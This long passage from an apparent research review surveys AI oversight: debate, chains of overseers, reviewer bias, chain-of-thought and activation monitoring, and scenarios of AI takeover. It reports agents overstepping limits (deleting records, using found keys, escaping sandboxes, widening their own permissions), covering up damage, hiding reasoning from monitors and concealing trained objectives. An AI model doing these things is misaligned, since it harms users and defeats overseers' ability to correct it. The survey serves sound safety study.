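*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the experiment, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the solution, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions.

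The other two pairings showed no benefit. In both, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had the critic's opinion. This resembles the complacency of people who supervise reliable machines. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, but before using a critic, a company could run the same test to measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

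Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds of argument and found no measurable loss. A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit at lower cost. This may not hold when the first objection is misleading, as in the passport example, or when developers use debate to train models.

### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. If the overseen system's rating in the game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

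*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues model how an AI system's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The rating stays flat until the system is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line until it has mastered the game. The line can be steeper for overseers or for the systems they oversee, so a 400-point gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap in the game.

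| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time in debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. More encouragingly, more capable judges succeeded more often in debate, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

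These estimates can be applied to chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. A chain works only if every link does. Suppose overseeing is so much easier than escaping notice that an overseer succeeds half the time against a system 400 points stronger. With one model halfway between them, each link succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. Without that advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and the two-link chain 6%. Chains therefore help most when overseeing is easier than escaping notice.

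The percentages are unreliable as forecasts because the games were simple and the models are now old. The overseen systems were also trying to defeat their overseers, whereas an agent that has misread a request has no reason to hide its work. It should be easier to catch if the reviewer has understood the request correctly.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when it gets different things wrong from the agent it reviews. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

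similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simplified version of the measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. If they agree on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

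Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This trend is worrying for anyone who hopes that better AI reviewers will make up for the limits of human ones. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, and the researchers did not establish what causes the similarity.

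Newer models still repeat their mistakes. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (October 2026), Shi, Gan and Jiang gave models 260 screenshots, each with an instruction, and asked where to click. They then checked how often a second attempt landed on the same wrong spot.

| Model that made the error | Repeated by the same model | Repeated by a different model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |
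| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |

GPT-6.1 missed the target on 23 of 260 clicks. Asking it again and flagging any disagreement caught only four of those errors, while comparing its clicks with Gemini 3.8's caught 14. Gemini 3.8 missed three times as many targets, but it was the better check because its errors were different from GPT-6.1's. It also raised more false alarms than asking GPT-6.1 again. The comparison would have flagged about 37 clicks for a closer look, and 23 of those were correct.

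Using a different model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *ConClick* (2026) compared ten models on five sets of tasks and found that models often click on the same wrong button or menu item. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the marking, though. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined clicks rejected by one widely used test, which Shi and colleagues' experiment also drew on. Among the stronger models, about a fifth of the rejected clicks would have done what the user asked, for example by hitting a second button with the same function.

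### Reviewers that overrate the work

AI reviewers also tend to be too generous. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that finished code for each of 100 difficult software tasks would pass its tests. Each agent reviewed work by another copy of the same model, and could explore the project but not run anything.

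| Model | Actual success | Predicted after ordinary review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The last column shows the results when the reviewer had to find problems before giving an estimate. In one task, the code was supposed to make a library website return a new kind of book identifier, but it failed. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and put the chance of success at 85%. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the results, and put the chance at 25%.

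Lower estimates help in choosing what to check only if they fall more for bad work than for good. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by almost the same amount for both, so they became no better at distinguishing the two. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for incorrect code, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The bug hunt also cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

Having a different model review the code did not fix the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated Gemini's code lower than its own, but Gemini rated GPT's code even higher than its own. These models are from late 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Advani found that AI judges often missed false success even when they had the full task specification, so a lack of information about the task does not fully explain the problem.

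### When the reviewer gets the same request

An AI reviewer that finds every bug could still approve the wrong product. Suppose a company gives a reviewer the meme website, the agent's log and the developer's message, "could we paginate?" The reviewer can compare the work with the message and the log, and test whether the page functions, but whether it objects to infinite scroll depends on how it interprets "paginate".

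| Failure | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| Page buttons lead nowhere | Click them and see |
| Every fiftieth meme is missing | Compare the pages with the database |
| The agent reports a test it never ran | Look for the test in the log |
| The agent ignored a written instruction | Compare the work with the instruction |
| The agent built infinite scroll instead of pages | Object only if it reads "paginate" differently |

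Shi and colleagues prove that if two situations produce exactly the same outputs, no rule based only on those outputs can accept the work in one and reject it in the other. A developer who wants numbered pages and a developer who wants scrolling can both type "could we paginate?" and receive the same website. An AI reviewer that sees only the message and the website must treat the two cases alike. It can guess from what developers usually mean, and may often guess better than the agent did, but it will still be wrong about some developers.

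Adding reviewers exposes the ambiguity only if they read the word differently, as with repeated runs of an agent. Giving them the rest of the conversation or the developer's earlier projects helps if that material shows which meaning the developer intended.

Debate can resolve the question if the developer is the judge. An opponent only has to point out that the site has no next page, and the developer will know at once that this is a fault. An AI judge with only the original message would not know this, and might reasonably side with the agent. The same applies to critics. A company that uses AI reviewers to save people's time should therefore keep asking people about the purpose of the work, even if it stops asking them about the code.

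A critic could prepare that question by listing the assumptions behind the work, for example that "paginate" means continuous scrolling. The developer could confirm or reject this in seconds. But the critic would first have to notice that the agent had made an assumption, and agents often treat vague requests as clear. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewers to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps, but did not test whether the reviewers could find other plausible readings of the request.

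## What can be checked besides the finished output?

The developer of the meme site could have caught the misreading in the agent's plan, before it wrote any code. A supervisor who sees only the request and the finished page has to guess the agent's goal. The agent's plan, the record of its actions, the state it leaves things in, its written reasoning and the activity inside the model can all help identify that goal, though some reveal much more than others.

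### The plan before the work starts

Before starting work, an agent can restate the goal in its own words and propose tests of success. For the meme page, one test might be that clicking "next" replaces the first 20 memes with the next 20. Infinite scroll would fail that test even if it ran smoothly. The developer can catch a misunderstanding by noticing that a concrete description of the result isn't what they had in mind, even if they don't know that "paginate" is ambiguous.

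Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that most approval systems have users approve single commands, although users care about the outcome. A log can show 47 approvals without showing what outcome they lead to. In one of Huang's cases, an investor was using a coding agent from Replit and had written his main constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records from his database and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. Each step had looked plausible by itself. Huang prefers tools that have the user approve a desired end state before any coding starts. That is a sensible lesson from a few bad cases, but nobody has tested the approach on those cases.

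There is better evidence that explicit boundaries help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But someone had to think of that boundary first, and the experiment does not show how often reading a plan exposes a misunderstood goal.

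An agent can also state a plan correctly and then depart from it. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an email agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her email in bulk.

A stricter proposal, which Huang takes from a Google DeepMind framework, is to delegate a task only if software can verify the outcome. This would rule out much of the work people want agents to do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software development is unusual because programs can check the code and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's assessment, and there is no known correct answer to compare a long-range plan against.

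### The record of actions

A log of an agent's commands, searches and file changes shows what it did, even when its own report is wrong. OverclaimBench used such logs to find agents that claimed to have reviewed files they never opened. A log can also show that an agent pursued a narrower goal than the one it was given. The agent that listed nine contracts with price rises opened only 120 of the 200 files, which a reviewer could learn from the log but not from the list.

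Reviewers can also check logs to see how an agent got its result. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last stage of each with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 cases as serious, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts include only the cases that the monitor recognised. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it, without asking, to read Slack messages as that service. The user could not have learned this from an explanation of the duplicate notifications, even a perfect one.

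The record is less helpful when two goals would lead to the same actions, as they did in the refund agent's first 500 decisions. OpenAI expects that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, the actions alone would be incriminating enough, but it warns that they may not show whether poor work was deliberate or an honest mistake.

### The state of the world afterwards

A shop can check whether a refund is in its database without asking the agent. Independent checks like this may explain why false successes made up only 3% of failures in Advani's telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could see whether the phone worked.

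Finding a problem is not enough if the agent decides what to do about it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, November 2026) examines agents that get their information through APIs, the interfaces that let one program request data from another. Suppose an agent asks a medical database how many liver samples came from women, but gets the name of the sex filter slightly wrong. Some databases ignore a filter they don't recognise and return the number of all liver samples, with no error message. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault, and some counts were as much as 691 times too large.

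The researchers' software catches many of these faults by sending extra queries and checking that the numbers add up:

N(liver, women) + N(liver, not women) = N(liver).

Suppose the database holds 120 liver samples. If it ignores the second condition in both queries on the left, each query returns 120, for a total of 240. The software can then detect that the count is wrong, although this check doesn't give the right one.

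Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on a failed check, using seven openly available models and faults that they had planted.

| What the software did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Made no check | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Warned the agent and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% |

The agents registered the warnings but mostly gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on normal runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped some models far more than others, with error rates ranging from 0% to 59%, but no model exceeded 4% when the software withheld the value. Three GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern, with wrong answers falling from 70.2% to 0.5%. A warning alone worked fairly well for one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for the other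 two.

Withholding the value reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents nearly always said that they could not determine the count. This is still better for a supervisor, since it turns silent errors into visible ones. The protection was weaker against six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the software, reducing wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Some of those faults produced wrong numbers that still added up.

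The results on real databases were more useful to someone who needs an answer. The researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. When the software rejected any filter that the database didn't list, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

These agents had the right goal but bad information. Checking the state of the world can also expose a wrong goal, but only if someone has specified what the right state would be. For example, a reviewer can use the database to confirm that a refund went through, but not that the shop would have wanted to pay it.

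### The agent's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why this text can reveal what a model intends. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, and information within the stack flows only from earlier layers to later ones. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down and read it again. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can read by default.

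Models also tend to write down their thoughts even when they don't need to, and some have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning while cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

When an agent misreads a request, its reasoning might state the wrong goal explicitly, such as "the user wants more memes to load as they scroll". The developer would spot the mistake at once, but a monitor that looks for bad intentions would miss it because there are none. To catch a wrong-goal failure, the monitor needs the intended goal to compare with the one in the reasoning.

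An agent whose reasoning shows that it understands a limit may still exceed it. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, Astra considered the scope of its task in every one of a sample of runs chosen because they seemed likely to go out of bounds, but it still often went beyond that scope.

The larger worry is that this source of evidence may be fading. Early in 2026 it looked fairly secure. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities told models to reason in certain ways, for instance to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (March 2026). A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

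By September, GPT-6 Astra was following such instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The earlier study had found that reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra's ability to do this grew during reinforcement learning. It did not yet know why.

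OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information about its misbehaviour, and that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. When it works that way, a monitor can check only its actions. However, most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that told it to try, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) also distinguishes a model's ability to control its reasoning from its use of that ability to mislead.

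OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, and OpenAI does not expect this trend to reverse by itself. The study found that better initial training and some design changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies.

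*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies faulty rewards as another cause of reasoning that is harder to monitor, so the mistake that gives an agent the wrong goal may also make that goal harder to detect. Grading the reasoning during training is risky because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. OpenAI accidentally did this with some models and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

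Readable reasoning can also be misleading. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. To test for this, researchers add a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for relying on a model's written reasoning. The model has to need it for complex work, people have to be able to read it, it has to reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading it has to reveal something that watching the actions alone doesn't. They examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported on all five conditions, though each condition had been reported on by at least one company.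 The companies also measure the conditions differently, so an outsider can't easily tell whose models produce the most readable reasoning.

### Activity inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it works, known as its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern in them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into features, many of which people can interpret, such as one that is active when the text is about regulation. In principle, these methods could reveal a goal that the model never writes down.

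The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, so they would know what an audit should find. First they trained it on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. This suggested that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. They also trained it not to reveal that aim.

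Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The experiment shows that people can find a hidden goal that a model does not disclose when questioned. It does not show that the teams could have found the goal from the activations alone, because searching the training data helped them greatly.

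Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the teams. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 planted behaviours and trained it not to confess. The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With its best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue and did not look inside the target, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.

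Tools that analysed the models' activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. On the groups trained most strongly against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. In one case, the evidence was easier to get than to interpret, as with silent defects in code. Some models had learned to store the expected answers to impossible programming problems and present them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

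The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and newer models may use the same tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

Auditing works better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models at Anthropic. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had been trained to conceal what they were doing.

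Companies have begun to use internal signals in daily monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes form the first layer of OpenAI's system, and other models then read the reasoning, the tool use and sometimes the full record. OpenAI tested the system on recorded activity from July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident and knew what it had to catch. The test also covered all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

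### What a model knows and what it reports

Training a model to answer questions about what it knows would be simpler. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, explained why this is hard in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch the vault through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the system may have information that the diamond is gone, and the owners want it to tell them.

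The owners could train the system on questions whose answers they know. But the system could do well in that training in at least two ways. It could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person looking at the camera picture would believe. When the picture is accurate, both methods give the same answer and earn the same reward. They differ only when the picture is misleading, which is when the owners need help.

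Mistakes in the training data make this worse. Suppose the owners label 1,000 examples and mislabel 20 because the camera footage misled them. Training would then favour a system that predicts the owners' beliefs, which matches all 1,000 labels, over one that reports the information it has, which matches only 980. This is also goal misgeneralization, with honesty as the intended goal.

ARC considered a series of training methods and for each found a case in which the system could still learn to predict people's beliefs. A probe trained on people's labels may also learn to detect what people believe. This problem matters less when an agent has skipped some files. Greenblatt's agents often admitted to unfinished work when he asked, and anyone could confirm it from the log. The problem is greatest on hard-to-check tasks, where the agent may have information that its supervisors lack and they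 can't tell a true answer from one that is merely convincing.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A company can also limit the damage an agent could do, even without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund at most $50 per customer and $1,000 a day, and a person reviews the accounts every week. If the agent has learned to refund anyone who asks, the shop loses at most $7,000 before the next review. The caps work equally well if the cause is a misread instruction, a bad reward or a software bug. However, they delay refunds to honest customers who are owed more than $50, and the shop can't use them to determine whether its agent has learned the wrong goal.

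Narrow permissions help only if the agent can't widen them. In one case that OpenAI's monitor flagged, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. Astra let the helper take every available action in the user's chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each one. The helper might have done its job perfectly, in which case the user would have had no reason to check its permissions.

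Asking for permission protects people only if the software blocks the action until a person answers, just as withholding a suspect value worked better than warning the agent about it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Making actions reversible gives people time to discover a mistake. An email agent can move messages to a folder instead of deleting them, and a shop can hold each refund for a day before paying it. But the delay helps only if somebody checks the refunds before they are paid. The means of recovery should also be outside the agent's control. After Replit's agent deleted the investor's records, it wrongly told him that he couldn't get them back.

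OpenAI now uses much tighter limits for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training them without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that teams of its strongest models try to break out of. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed why isolation alone is not enough. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network setting. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

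Restrictions like these apply only to the agent's own actions. An agent that only reads documents and writes recommendations already has very narrow permissions, and nothing it does needs undoing. If it recommends the wrong drug or approves an unsafe design, the people who follow its advice carry out the harmful action using their own permissions.

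## How could an unnoticed wrong goal lead to catastrophe?

If an agent recommends the wrong drug, some patients will suffer, but doctors will probably notice eventually and stop using it. A wrong goal becomes catastrophic only if it does enormous harm and people discover it too late to undo the damage. Researchers have described two main ways this could happen. In the first, people gradually hand more of the economy and government to AI systems that pursue proxies, until nobody can tell what those systems are doing or take back control. The second could happen inside a single company, if AI agents do the research on whether a new AI system is safe and their mistakes persuade the company to release an unsafe one.

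### When the numbers look good

Paul Christiano described the gradual route to catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that score well, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing which arguments work, but it can't learn by trial and error whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly.

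Christiano gives reported crime as one example of an easy measure that stands in for what we care about, actual crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI system that prevented 100 burglaries would cut reports to 540, if victims still reported 60%. A system that made the reporting form so tedious that only half of victims finished it would cut reports to 500 without preventing any burglaries. A mayor who looked only at reported crime would prefer the second system.

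The city could fix this by surveying households about burglaries. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the systems become more complex, people will need AI to design the repairs too, and that AI will also pursue something measurable. Meanwhile, people really will be getting richer, so sensible people will disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when most of them agree that something is.

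Christiano also described a more sudden catastrophe. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and a system that seeks influence will do well in training because doing well gets it deployed. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems. If society came to depend on them, a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover. Smaller failures might warn people in time, but Christiano pointed out that if people are good at fixing those, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act.

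### A world full of auditors

*What failure looks like* says little about why ordinary safeguards would fail. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a world where those safeguards work well for a long time. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment plan for themselves, so they judge AI systems by their results. At first, this approach fails in familiar ways. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure communications from the city still look normal.

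Whenever people discover a problem, they fix it by penalising the systems. The systems learn that people usually discover fraud, so they stop committing it. People add more auditors, cameras and satellites, and then auditors to check those auditors. People become healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have.

Eventually, AI systems build and maintain the sensors as well. Their goal is to keep the sensors from ever recording trouble, which they can do by preventing trouble or by taking over the sensors. Once they can take over all the sensors without leaving a trace, they do so, and they stop or kill anyone who might interfere. This is the same problem as the missing diamond and the misleading camera, except that the sensors now monitor a whole economy instead of a vault.

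Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder than he expects and that society handles AI more competently than he expects, and it ends worse than he expects. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as a forecast. He also thought slower progress would make the story much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Could people correct the drift?

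The early steps of the story have some experimental support. Pan and colleagues' larger networks raised average traffic speed by leaving cars stuck on a ramp, and Liang and colleagues' chatbots pleased customers while giving them worse advice. In both cases, the researchers could easily see what had gone wrong. A catastrophe would require that the people affected couldn't see the problem or couldn't do anything about it.

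Real outcomes are hard to fake for long. A badly designed bridge falls down, and a bank that invents its profits eventually can't pay its depositors. Liang and colleagues' chatbots became more truthful when customers saw the likely outcome of the advice before rating it. Christiano's story allows for this, so it needs an extra step in which AI systems corrupt every independent measurement before anyone can respond. That step has the least evidence behind it. In the story, people could see that something had gone wrong, but they have already lost the power to do anything about it.

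Readers of the story asked why an AI inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that the plan would depend on things people don't understand, such as the behaviour of tiny machines or many interacting computer systems, so it wouldn't look clearly bad even after someone pointed out every danger. He agreed that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

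Competition might also expose bad systems. If one investment fund's AI adviser invents its returns, a rival fund gains customers by proving it. This works when customers can check the accusation. If they can't, rivals have just as much reason to make false accusations, and customers learn to ignore them all. In Christiano's story, people train AI watchdogs to find frightening problems, and the watchdogs always find some, so the warnings lose their meaning.

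Competition corrects the failures that customers can recognise, but it also discourages anyone from pausing to look for the others. A country that shut down its automated factories while experts worked out what the factories were doing would fall behind its rivals, and in the story it has AI forecasts that show how far.

The law can force a pause that no company would choose alone. Regulators in the story shut down the Ponzi scheme, and later laws hold someone responsible for the damage that drones do. But courts usually need an identifiable injury and a responsible party, and a slow drift towards the wrong goals may involve neither. Christiano doubted that real governments would manage even as well as those in the story. He thought it likely that AI systems would commit fraud and theft much earlier, and that the means of dealing with these crimes would break down. That would also be terrible,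 but people would at least know that something was wrong.

Societies have also long lived with bad proxies. Companies chase profit and schools chase exam results, and people complain and change the rules. Christiano accepts that the early stages of his scenario would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. But the people who game today's measures are no cleverer than the people who catch them, and that may not be true of AI systems. On the other hand, if Hägele and colleagues are right that capable systems will fail more like industrial accidents, many of their errors will push in different directions instead of adding up to a steady drift.

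In the last step, people can no longer reverse what they have done. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to replace them. Nothing like this exists yet. Companies can still turn their agents off, and people would have to delegate far more work to AI before that changed.

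### Mistakes in safety research

The second route needs much less to go wrong, because one bad decision to release a system could be enough. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on how to make their successors safe. This research leads to an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the company releases the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

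Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. But training rewards these agents for research that people approve of, while the company needs correct research. An agent that has learned to produce convincing assessments has the wrong goal even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Some errors would occur within a single piece of research. A company can't safely put a new system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to measure proxies, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and judge how much the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. An agent running such a test might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the system could infer from the name that it is being tested. It might then behave well, and a reviewer who read only the results would find them reassuring.

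An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is safe but all rely on the same assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers begin with even odds that the agent is safe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is safe as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are

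2¹⁰ : 1 = 1,024 : 1,

so the chance that the agent is unsafe is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that, even after reading the papers, the researchers should put a 10% chance on the shared assumption being false, and that if it is false the papers provide no evidence at all. The chance that the agent is unsafe is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

which is about 50 times as high. Ten more papers with the same assumption would seem to reduce the danger to one in a million, but the true figure would stay at about 5%.

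Human researchers make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in research done by AI agents. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, like the revealing file name, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can also write so many papers that nobody can work out how the findings depend on one another. Finally, research by systems far more capable than people may use arguments that people can't follow.

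Agents may eventually design the measures of safety as well. A flaw in one of those would affect every later study that used it.

Later experiments may not catch a mistake in an overall safety assessment, because the first real test may be the agent's release. An unsafe agent that passed would also help to assess its successor. If each assessment had a 5% chance of passing an unsafe agent, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

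This argument is not an experimental result, and some of it is open to challenge. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write about it in their reasoning or are obviously deceptive. A company can also get some safe feedback by first releasing a new system to a few users with tight limits. But a limited release can't reveal a goal that affects the system's behaviour only when it has more freedom. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal likewise didn't show until researchers moved the coin.

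Debate might help people judge individual papers. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing versions of debate have no good way to combine evidence with related errors, which is the main difficulty in making an overall assessment.

### Can agents do this research yet?

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research that the agents haven't seen. Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

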